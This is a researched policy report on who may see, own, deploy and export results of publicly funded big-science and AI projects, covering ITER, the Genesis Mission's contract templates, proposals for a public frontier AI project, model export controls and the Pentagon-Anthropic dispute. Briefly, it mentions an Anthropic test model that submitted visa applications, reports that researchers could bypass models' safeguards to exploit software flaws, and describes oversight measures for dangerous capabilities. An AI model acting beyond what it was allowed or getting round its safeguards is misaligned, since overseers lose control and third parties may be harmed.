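In November 2023 the ITER Council asked the organisation to work with private fusion companies. *Launch of the Private Sector Fusion Engagement project* (Coblentz, 2024) describes the resulting scheme, which began a year later. A company asks a help desk for documents, and staff check whether export controls or someone else's IP prevent their release. The company then signs a user agreement. By April 2026 ITER had shared more than 10,000 documents in this way, according to its *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project*. The scheme is a mild version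 of the atomic access permit, since it lets private firms read a public project's files for their own business. The total shows demand, but not how many of the documents a reactor designer would find useful.

Releasing software took longer than ITER expected. In November 2024 Coblentz called the release of its main modelling suite, IMAS, "imminent". ITER could publish the code it owned outright, but IMAS also relied on other people's background IP, which ITER was licensed to use for the project but not to give away. The following April, Loarte (2025) reported in *ITPA and IMAS now accessible to privately funded fusion initiatives* that ITER was still asking those owners for permission. They agreed, and the suite became open source in late 2025. Anyone can now use it, including companies from countries outside ITER.

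Closer partnerships are rare. ITER has signed one cooperation agreement with a private fusion firm, TAE Technologies, mainly for research on neutral beams, which heat the plasma with fast-moving atoms. Until 2025, the expert groups that coordinate the members' fusion research admitted company staff only as occasional guests. Opening the groups to companies required changing a separate international agreement. Two companies, Commonwealth Fusion Systems of the United States and ENN of China, have since completed the formalities.

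Private firms still cannot get suppliers' trade secrets from ITER, because ITER is licensed to use them only for work on its own machine. A start-up might therefore receive a drawing of the wall panel but not know how to bond the tiles. Companies based outside the seven members cannot request documents. The reactor has not yet run, so there are no operating results to share. The European Parliament reported that the first plasma had slipped from 2025 to 2035, by which time some start-ups hope to have results from their own machines.

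### Whether sharing deterred suppliers

The best evidence that IP terms put firms off is that Fusion for Energy, Europe's agency for ITER, improved them in October 2013. It promised contractors ownership of all the IP they generated, with exclusive rights to exploit it outside fusion and non-exclusive rights within it. Research Professional News' *Revamped finance plan to lure businesses to Iter* (2013) presents this as an attempt to make the work more attractive. But the same package also reduced firms' liability for accidents, financial guarantees, insurance costs and paperwork, any of which could have mattered more than the IP terms to a company deciding whether to bid.

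The offer also didn't change the treaty's sharing duties. The agency could give up its own claim to an invention, but not the other members' claims, so it was generous about uses outside fusion, where the treaty requires very little. The offer didn't extend to every contract. Casteras (2024) told bidders in a tender briefing, *Intellectual Property Provisions Info Day OMF-1609*, that the agency would own everything new, although it encouraged contractors to commercialise the results.

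The sharing duties probably deterred few suppliers in ITER's early years, because there was no commercial fusion market to lose and the annex protected the trade secrets that firms sold to other industries. The duties may deter more bidders today. Fusion start-ups need many of the same parts, and if a start-up can get a licence to an invention through its own government, the inventor may lose a customer.

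## The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the US Department of Energy's AI-for-science programme, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade by combining AI with the government's scientific data, laboratories and supercomputers. The department is setting terms with companies that already sell AI models, whereas ITER's members wrote their sharing rules before anyone could sell a fusion reactor. The programme's contract templates are unusually explicit about who owns model weights, which the defence data rules do not mention.

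### Promises and contracts

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes these as memorandums of understanding, which normally record the signatories' aims without binding them to act. The announcement gives no terms on who may see or own the results. By March 2026 the list of collaborators had grown to 51, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law firm's blog.

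A consortium followed in February. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists its jobs as matching partners, publicising funding and hosting working groups. The research organisation RTI International manages it. Unlike SEMATECH, the consortium does not run a shared research programme. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Public-Private Partnerships Team* (2026) limits its work for collaborators to "non-technical contract management and meeting planning", and leaves the technical assessment of new partnerships to a rotating six-person council.

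By July the consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies. Its members had promised more than $800 million in computing, access to AI models, expertise and money, according to the Department of Energy (2026). In October, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) put the total at $2.4 billion, with Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. The July announcement does not explain what the companies get in return. Some may hope that scientists who start with free credits will come to depend on their models.

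The research awards are smaller but come with detailed terms. The Department of Energy announced its first selections, covering all 50 states, on 22 July 2026 in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, with $293 million available. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a team led by Idaho National Laboratory that hopes to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

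Companies matter more than those 19 projects suggest. The department expected every team in Phase II, the stage for larger projects, to include both a company and a laboratory. A company must contribute at least 20 per cent of the cost of research, or half the cost of a demonstration. In October the department added 12 Phase II and six Phase I projects and put the first-year total at 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The new Phase II awards are worth $159 million, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

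A selected team still has to negotiate a contract. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), posted on 2 July, contains the templates, which leave names, sums and some of the most important choices blank. They show what the department offered but not what any team accepted. Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026) is part of an actual contract, the management and operating contract for the physics laboratory near Chicago. It sets nearly the same terms on data and foreign transfers for Genesis projects, and the laboratory must pass them on to its subcontractors.

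### How the documents fit together

Suppose a Californian company has trained a general chemistry model at its own expense. A national laboratory has decades of measurements on solvents that separate rare-earth metals from ore. The two win an award to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the laboratory's data so that it can suggest better solvents. The company leads the project, and the partners would use up to five documents:

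| Document | Parties | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Funding agreement | The department and the company | Payment, foreign participation, export law and classification |
| Patent appendix, standard or simplified | The same | Inventions |
| Data appendix, open or proprietary | The same | Secrecy and, in the proprietary version, transfers abroad |
| Bridge agreement, with or without a data use agreement | The laboratory's operator and the company | Joint work, and each side's rights in what the other produces |
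| Data use agreement | The same | Ownership of models, deployment and safety testing |

The funding agreement is an "other transaction", so its terms are negotiable. The department either reimburses costs or pays a fixed sum for each milestone. Under the milestone option, the partners first sign their own agreements, then prepare the data, then build the model. The company must give the department a copy of its agreement with the laboratory, but may black out business-sensitive parts that officials do not need in order to check compliance.

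Under both patent appendices, a company of any size keeps its inventions without needing a patent waiver. The government gets its usual free licence, which expressly extends to the American Science Cloud, the department's platform for sharing models and scientific data. March-in rights and the strict manufacturing rule of 2021 also apply. The manufacturing rule suits a patented solvent better than a model, because model weights can be copied without a factory. Where the model can go depends mainly on the data appendix.

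Under the open data appendix, the government has unlimited rights in everything the company delivers and encourages publication. The proprietary appendix lets the company protect the prepared data and the model for a fixed period, but restricts transfers abroad. The company cannot protect general performance results, so outsiders should at least learn how well the model works.

The bridge agreement uses the legal authority for CRADAs. The partners exchange no money, and each side's own contract with the department governs its inventions. The laboratory also offers the company an option to negotiate an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field of use.

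### What counts as an AI artifact

The templates apply most of their AI terms to an "AI artifact". The definition covers the datasets, code, models with their architecture and weights, prompts, outputs, documentation, test suites and synthetic data that anyone creates, uses or improves under the project agreement. Outputs belong on the list because a rival can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a technique called distillation. If the definition covered only weights, the company could sell a million of the solvent model's answers and still claim that it had not shared the model.

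The word "used" also covers the company's original chemistry model. To protect the model, the data use agreement separates background artifacts, which a party owned or controlled before the agreement, from project artifacts, which the partners develop in the project.

These two definitions omit work the company does outside the project after the agreement begins. Suppose the company trains a better chemistry model with its own money in the second year and switches the project to it. The new model did not exist before the agreement and did not come out of the project, so it fits neither definition. Definitions of background IP normally cover such work. An AI company may replace its models several times during a three-year award, so it would be wise to have the background IP definition widened before signing.

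### Who owns the fine-tuned weights

The template gives the partners three options for a fine-tuned model.

Under the first, whoever develops the weights owns them. If the company's engineers do the training, the company owns the solvent model, even though the laboratory supplied the data. Use of the solvent model still depends on the licence for the original model.

The second option is joint ownership. The template does not specify whether one owner can license the weights without the other's consent or how the two would divide the income. Fusion for Energy's joint-ownership clauses for ITER cover both points.

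Under the third option, the laboratory gets the architecture and training code, and the company gets the task-specific weights. Each grants the other a free licence for government purposes and for the project. This could work well if the laboratory designed the model, but it makes little sense in the example, where the architecture came from the company.

Engineers can make the solvent model by fine-tuning the company's original weights throughout, which leaves much of what the original model learned in the finished file, or by training a small add-on that does nothing by itself. Either way, the laboratory may be unable to use the solvent model without the company's original one. The template licenses background artifacts, such as the original model, only for the project and requires a separate licence for any use afterwards. A laboratory could therefore own half of the solvent model and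 have no right to run it after the project ends. The Pentagon has a similar problem with the F-35.

The department has one partial safeguard. When the company delivers the model, it must certify that it has sufficient rights in every component, including any pre-trained model, for the finished model to run on the American Science Cloud. But this certificate does not give the laboratory a licence. The laboratory should ask for one before the project starts, while the company still needs the laboratory's data.

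Delivering the original model is risky for the company too. The government gets unlimited rights in any data delivered without an authorised protective notice. The proprietary appendix defines privately developed software but provides no notice for it, and the notice for other private data excludes software. If the original weights count as software, the company could lose control of its main asset by delivering a copy. The company could instead host the model and give the laboratory access, but the government would then depend on the company to keep the service running.

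### Who may deploy the model

Ownership does not settle who may put the model into use. The data use agreement offers two deployment licences, and the partners choose one.

If the company is to deploy the model, it gets a free and irrevocable licence to copy, adapt and distribute all the project's artifacts, including the parts the laboratory owns, for deployment within the United States. The department and the laboratory keep their own broad licences, but for two years after the project they may not distribute non-public artifacts outside the government, except to support contractors and laboratory operators who sign a confidentiality agreement.

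If the laboratory is to deploy it, the department and the laboratory's operator get the American deployment licence. The company may still use and modify the artifacts, but may share them only with its own support contractors, in confidence. This restriction has no end date and no exception for weights the company owns, so a company that negotiated for ownership could still be barred from distributing its own model.

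A company might still be able to run the model on its own servers and sell the answers. The restriction covers outputs that the partners produced during the project, but probably not answers to customers' later questions. A separate clause requires the partners to coordinate before any commercial use, but doesn't clearly give either one a veto. The ability to sell answers may be the most valuable point in the contract for an AI company, because many AI companies sell access to their models rather than copies.

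The project licence lets each side use the other's artifacts for project work and for "internal, non-commercial R&D". It does not seem to allow the company to train its next commercial model on the laboratory's measurements. The partners must keep training logs and records of data sources for the project's models, but nobody routinely inspects what the company trains outside the project.

### Limits on secrecy and foreign transfers

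The data use agreement protects data for up to five years from the date it was first produced, which is the usual maximum under a CRADA. Fermilab has the same limit unless the department authorises something else. When the period ends, the government has unlimited rights in its copy of the data.

The company may get less than five years of protection. Under the data use agreement, protective markings apply "except as expressly identified in the Deployment Licenses", and the licence that lets the company deploy the model restricts the laboratory for only two years after the project. The funding agreement, however, bars disclosure outside the government for the whole protection period. A company counting on five years should have the department resolve this conflict in writing.

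The proprietary appendix sets two further limits on the company's transfers. The first has no end date and bars the company from giving non-public data or rights to any entity with ownership, interest or control from a country of concern, unless the department approves in writing. The countries are China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus, and the department can change the list on its own.

The second, called "U.S. First Deployment", applies the same restriction to all other foreign countries for two years after the funding agreement ends. Despite its name, it does not require anyone to deploy the model in the United States. It also sets no minimum foreign stake, so on a strict reading the department would have to approve a sale to an American company with a single British shareholder. The version in the data use agreement omits the word "interest", which may make it narrower.

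Suppose the company owns the solvent model's weights, has the right to deploy it, finishes training at the end of the second year and completes the project at the end of the third:

| Period | The company | The laboratory and the department | A British customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | Uses the model for the project and internal research; must coordinate with the laboratory before selling it | Use it for the project and internal research | No US-first restriction yet, on a literal reading |
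| Years 4 and 5 | May deploy it in the United States | May use it, but not distribute it beyond the government and its support contractors | Needs the department's approval to get the weights |
| Years 6 and 7 | May also license its own weights abroad | May distribute it under the deployment licence, but perhaps not under the funding agreement | May get the weights, subject to export law |
| From year 8 | The same | Unlimited rights in the government's copy | The same |

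From the fourth year, the laboratory can make practical use of its rights only if it has a separate licence to the original chemistry model. A Chinese company would need the department's approval throughout.

The templates also try to prevent a repeat of the UniEnergy case, in which a lender sold the battery licence. The company must warn the department if insolvency is likely. All rights and access end at once if the department judges that a rights holder's financial trouble creates an unmanageable risk of a transfer to a country of concern. Insolvency alone does not trigger this clause, but a creditor could still challenge it, because American bankruptcy law often blocks clauses that end a contract when one party is insolvent.

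Other remedies are weaker for a model than for a patent licence. Any forbidden transfer is void, but that does not retrieve a file that someone has already copied. The department may also respond to a breach by removing the protective markings from the company's data. This would punish the company by exposing its secrets to competitors, but it would not keep the model from the foreign buyer.

### Whether open release is a way round the limits

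Both transfer limits have an exception for a free, non-exclusive licence to the general public, such as an open-source licence. The company needs permission to sell the solvent model to a Chinese firm, but may be able to release it openly for anyone to use, including Chinese firms. The exception makes some sense, because the limits stop a foreign rival from getting an advantage that American firms do not have, and an open release gives nobody an advantage. However, this reasoning does not account for the harm that openly releasing a dangerous model could cause.

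The exception to the US-first rule covers both intellectual property and non-public data, but the exception to the countries-of-concern ban mentions only intellectual property, which the templates define as inventions, copyrights and trademarks. It is unsettled whether American copyright law protects model weights. If it does not, posting the weights online might break the ban, because people in China could download them. The department probably meant both exceptions to permit open release, since it gives open-source licences as an example in each.

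Neither exception overrides export law, although the Commerce Department has since removed its export classification for model weights. The data use agreement also requires the partners to carry out a safety assessment and red-team testing before releasing a model that could help someone design a pathogen, make a chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure. In red-team testing, testers deliberately try to get harmful results. The solvent model could need these checks because it might also propose poisons.

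But the partners themselves decide whether a model is dangerous, and then test it themselves. The template does not require an outside tester or set a test result that would block release. Under the template, high-risk artifacts "may be" restricted to approved users or withheld. If the partners release one, they must attach usage restrictions and technical safeguards suited to the risk.

That last condition is hard to reconcile with open-source release. The template suggests licences such as Apache and MIT, which let anyone use the material for any purpose, and people who have a model's weights can often train its safeguards away. Read strictly, the condition would therefore rule out an ordinary open-source licence for a high-risk model. The stronger protection in practice is that either the laboratory or the company can veto an open release.

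These checks do not apply to projects that choose openness from the start. The bridge agreement for open projects has no data use agreement, and Fermilab must use the open version for open research. The partners promise to publish their data, code and weights under an open-source licence once they have finished. Export law still applies, and the department can review the work for classification. Each partner has 30 days to object to a publication, but the other need only consider the objection. The funding agreement includes wording about designing models to reduce misuse, but officials may leave it out.

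The department thus requires safety tests for models that a company may keep private, but not for models that everyone will receive. Teams choose a route before they build the model and may learn only later what it can do, which is a problem if the department expects them to choose the open route only for harmless work. The Pentagon's advisers faced the same difficulty with chip recipes in 1982, and proposed that officials review publications. Genesis teams could add the red-team and gating clauses to an open project themselves, and the department could easily make those clauses standard.

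### Why the templates suit only unclassified work

The funding agreement covers "unclassified, publicly releasable research" and gives the company no access to classified information. The department does not expect the work to produce classified results, but may review it at any time. If the company thinks it has produced something that needs classification, it must notify the department, send the information by registered mail and restrict access while it waits.

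The company's duty to wait ends 30 days after the department's classification office receives the information. For information on producing or using nuclear material, the company has up to 180 days to submit it, and the duty to restrict access ends 90 days after the office receives it. If the office misses its deadline, the contract no longer requires the company to hold the result back.

This could go wrong with the solvent model. Chemists also use solvents to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. If the model identified a much better solvent for that job, the company, without a clearance or access to the department's classified guidance, would have to recognise that the result might be secret. If the company sent the result in and got no answer for 90 days, it might conclude that it could publish.

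That conclusion could be a serious mistake. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it is created, and a lapsed contract deadline does not declassify it. The deadline may matter more for other national security information, because the department could decide to classify a result after the company had lawfully released it. Time limits are a reasonable way to protect researchers in ordinary science from an office that never replies, but they are risky for a model that can produce thousands of results a day, any of which might need review.

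If the department classifies a result, the company must hand over all the classified material, and the government may end the agreement with the company's consent. The template does not cover what happens if the classified information is in the model's weights. The company might have to surrender the solvent model, including whatever remains in it of the company's original chemistry model. The template does not provide for compensation, or for continuing the work with cleared staff at a secure site. The department asked companies for ideas on AI for national security in a separate request, which closed in January 2026.

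## Proposals for a public frontier AI project and the rules now in force

In a public frontier AI project, a government or group of governments would pay for and direct work on the most capable models, while private firms supplied staff, computing power or existing models. As of December 2026, no government has announced that it is running one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom knew of none, national or international, when he wrote *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Since then, governments have mostly bought or adapted what companies make. Companies in the Genesis Mission bring models they have already trained.

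Most of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work at least as well as people can. They generally cover speed and security more thoroughly than the question of who would own the result.

### How companies would take part

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give their supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating. Like DuPont, the companies would be paid contractors, but the commission did not say whether they would also give up their inventions,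 as DuPont did.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily into one national effort, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. He compared this to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The comparison leaves the most important terms open, including the government's access to technical data. Under its contract with Lockheed, the Pentagon lacked technical data it later needed for the F-35.

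If companies did not volunteer, the government might turn to the Defense Production Act, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, who looks at how to make a centralised project safer without endorsing one. The president can use the Act to make companies accept national defence contracts and to control who gets the materials, services and facilities that the work needs. A government that took most of the advanced chips for its own project could in effect stop anyone else from training frontier models, without nationalising any company. She notes that the extent of these powers is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Even if the powers were broad enough, a contract would still have to specify who owned the weights.

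Daniel Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, proposes that the national laboratories help several rival AI companies at once, with supercomputer time and advice from their scientists. Confidentiality agreements and separate teams would protect each company's IP, as they do at Idaho National Laboratory for competing reactor designers. He rejects a simple copy of the Manhattan Project because private companies already hold most of the technology and are paying to develop it. Poneman was deputy energy secretary from 2009 to 2014 and later ran Centrus, the enrichment company once called USEC.

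Poneman's plan is the clearest of the American plans about access, and the laboratories have long experience of working this way. But this approach may suit AI less well than reactors. A reactor designer's secrets are mostly in drawings and test data, which a laboratory can lock away. In AI, just knowing which training method failed and why can be very valuable, and a scientist who had helped one company past such a failure would still know this when advising the next.

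European proposals often call for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory. The research network CLAIRE took up the idea in 2018. In February 2025 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used the comparison for a €20 billion plan to build "gigafactories", large computing centres to be funded with public and private money. That November the Commission launched the RAISE pilot, which pools computing, data and funding for scientists who use AI. Both schemes provide resources and leave researchers and companies to run their own projects. The EU does not appear to have set up a central laboratory to train frontier models.

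CERN's rules would be an awkward model for a public AI laboratory. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. The publication requirement suits particle physics, where hardly anyone could misuse a measurement. An AI laboratory under the same requirement might have to release weights that its safety staff wanted to withhold, and companies would be reluctant to lend it their models.

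### What the proposals leave out

| Proposal | Access | Ownership of new models | Later commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Aschenbrenner | The merged companies' researchers work inside one highly secure project | No clear terms | No clear terms |
| Poneman | Each company's work stays separate from its rivals' | Protects what companies bring, silent on what they make | Assumes companies will compete, but sets no terms |
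| Hastings-Woodhouse | Staff must report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders | Not among the seven safety features | Not among the seven safety features |
| Bostrom | The company decides, within security rules | The company, and so its shareholders | The company sells what it likes, within the law |
| CERN for AI | Usually open to scientists in member countries | Varies; CERN's rule would favour publication | Varies |

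If Congress funded the commission's programme as written, the officials negotiating each contract would have to settle the terms it leaves open. They would probably do so in a hurry, since the programme's purpose is to win a race. The Pentagon's experience with other transaction agreements suggests that the public's rights would then vary from company to company.

Hastings-Woodhouse addresses how to get sensitive results to the officials who need them, which the other authors mostly ignore. The engineers testing a model will be the first to learn that it can do something dangerous. She would require them to report at regular intervals, and also whenever the project increases its effective computing power by a set amount or a model shows a capability on an agreed list. Reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk team.

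She suggests handling emergencies with a system modelled on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would also give staff a formal way to dissent, with a representative who could speak for them without naming them, and ask Congress to create an expert board with the power to stop the training of a new model. Contractors' staff would need the same protections, because a company that hopes to renew its contract has a reason to withhold bad news.

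### The argument that no central project is needed

Bostrom thinks governments should leave AGI to companies whose shares people anywhere can buy. In one version, a foreign country could own up to about 20 per cent of a single American AGI company. The US government could block unsafe products and insist on vetting staff, but would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. Bostrom thinks the present situation is roughly like this, so supporters would mainly have to resist nationalisation.

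He argues that property law is older and sturdier than any institution that governments might invent for AGI. Wealthy and powerful people would defend the company because they owned part of it, and a rival country with a stake in it might feel less need to race. He also points out that outsiders could do little to supervise the Manhattan Project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman learned of it after he became president.

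Bostrom's argument about fairness uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Suppose all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

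The comparison doesn't prove much, because it assumes that people would own an AGI company in the same proportions as they own shares in general, and it treats money and influence as the same thing. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and might go to founders, so a few people could control a company that millions owned. He also suggests spreading data centres across several countries, as far as security permits, to make expropriation harder, but each extra site that held the weights would be another place to steal them from. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help, so even this model needs the state for security.

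### Making AI research secret from birth

Poneman wants Congress to pass a comprehensive law on the use and export of AI, as it did for nuclear energy in 1954. He does not ask for an AI version of Restricted Data, which would make certain weights or training methods secret as soon as a company produced them. The investor Marc Andreessen said in 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify areas of mathematics to control AI, as the government had once done with nuclear physics. That is only his account, but it alarmed many people in the industry.

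Existing secrecy law covers little of what AI companies do. If a model works out part of a nuclear bomb design, the answer is arguably Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it. For most other subjects, a 2009 executive order lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The order normally doesn't cover weights that a company trains for itself, but it would cover weights trained for a public project. The government could therefore gain the power to classify a frontier model by paying a company to train it.

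Timing is the best argument for going further. According to the subtitle of *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), developers "lose control" once model weights are published. An official who learned about a dangerous model only after that point would be too late to restrict access to it.

A secrecy law for AI would have difficulty defining what is secret. In 1945 Senator McMahon's committee could not separate basic nuclear science from its applications, and AI would be harder because the same training methods can produce a chemistry tutor or a cyberweapon. Thousands of engineers, many of them foreign nationals, use those methods every day, and an American law would not stop Chinese laboratories from publishing. A rule limited to particular results, such as the weights of any model that passes a test of its ability to design pathogens, would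 be easier to apply, though the company would not know whether it could discuss a test result until it had run the test.

### Export control of model weights

The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, now rescinded, applied to the weights of models trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the Japanese company Timewell. It exempted weights that anyone could download. The department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and formally did so 18 months later.

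On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

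Two weeks later Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. The department then lifted the controls on both models, and customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). The public did not learn what Anthropic had changed to satisfy officials (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

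This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Lawfare. The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code, so the company has not released technology. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model by distillation, but the deemed export rule does not cover compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls within days.

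Weights are different because whoever receives them has the whole model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay describes access to weights as "probably a technology release". No export category now names them, and unlisted technology can usually leave the country without a licence, except to embargoed places or for forbidden uses such as Chinese military intelligence. The department could still restrict them by sending another letter. A company that joined a public project would therefore have no list to consult, and some of its researchers might suddenly lose access to their own files.

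The November 2026 rule focuses on chips, requiring a licence to supply advanced ones to any data centre that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, as BIS explains. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to train a rival model abroad, but doesn't stop it from running a stolen model on chips it already has.

Export control lets the government stop a company from sharing a model, but the government can get the right to use the model only by contract.

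### The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

In 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototype uses of AI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's were other transaction agreements, which let each company negotiate its own intellectual property terms with the department. The department does not appear to have published those terms, though an argument about how it could use the models did become public.

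The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024. It wanted permission to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that law and military policy already covered these concerns. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

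The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was really over who would decide in doubtful cases. Anthropic's conditions would have added almost no restrictions if the law already ruled out everything it objected to, but laws and policies change, and people disagree about what they allow. It is reasonable for the military not to want to depend on a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation, and for a company to want some say in the limits on its product.

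The government did far more than change supplier. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the ban covered even business "unrelated to the military", and called the evidence for these actions "slim". The ban could have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies whose computers it uses, since they are defence contractors too.

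The California court ruled for Anthropic in August. A separate designation, made under a different law, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They upheld the designation on 25 September. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials then asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

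By then the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and had begun using frontier models tuned for the military, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The department could switch because other companies offered comparable models. A project that merged the leading companies into one, as Aschenbrenner expected, would remove that option.

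The standard data rights would not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic had trained Claude mainly with private money, so the government could use it only as the contract allowed. If the government had paid for the training, it could have insisted on a licence for any lawful use from the start. The licence might not be enough, because companies train their models to refuse some requests and a licence does not change that. To change it, the government would also need the weights and staff who could retrain the model.

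### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, who has called it "morally binding". In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

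The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models. Its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

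Both the accord and the task force coordinate policy. Neither is known to give the government a licence to use a model, part ownership of it or a copy of its weights. The task force does want information from companies, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which they would warn the government early about security breaches, hacks and ways to bypass their models' safeguards. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

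The task force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", but they have not announced a penalty. They may not need one, because a company that has seen Anthropic lose its Pentagon contracts and switch off two models within four months will probably report promptly, whether or not the law requires it. But a company that reports out of fear has a reason to tell officials as little as it safely can, and a task force without inspectors would struggle to notice omissions. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

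## One AI project under each set of terms

Most proposals for a public AI project do not settle ownership or later commercial use. A hypothetical example shows what would happen if officials used terms from the seven older cases to settle them.

Suppose a US agency pays an American AI firm $5 billion over three years to build a model that finds and repairs flaws in the software that runs electricity grids. The firm starts from a base model it trained with its own money. It also sells AI commercially and spends $10 billion a year training its own models. The agency supplies confidential records of past attacks and unrepaired flaws. Nothing in the project is classified at the start.

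The work produces four results:

- new weights, which the firm makes by fine-tuning its base model
- a training method that reaches the same performance with 30 per cent less computing
- a test showing that the new model can break into a common type of substation control system without human help, with the instructions that made it do so
- a secret dataset, which the firm's engineers curated from the agency's records

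Ten of the engineers then leave to found a company.

The table applies each case's main terms to these results. In the national laboratories row, the firm operates a laboratory. In the defence row, it signs an "other transaction" through a consortium. In the ITER row, the agency belongs to one of seven partner governments.

| Terms | See | Own | Send abroad | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic programme | Cleared staff, who see only what their jobs require | The government owns all four results | Nobody without government permission | Nobody without government permission |
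| National laboratories | Laboratory staff see everything; the firm's other staff see only results free of outsiders' secrets, probably just the method | The government, unless it lets the firm keep a patent on the method | The laboratory, after export review, but not the dataset | The firm may use the method in its products, with approval if the laboratory patents it |
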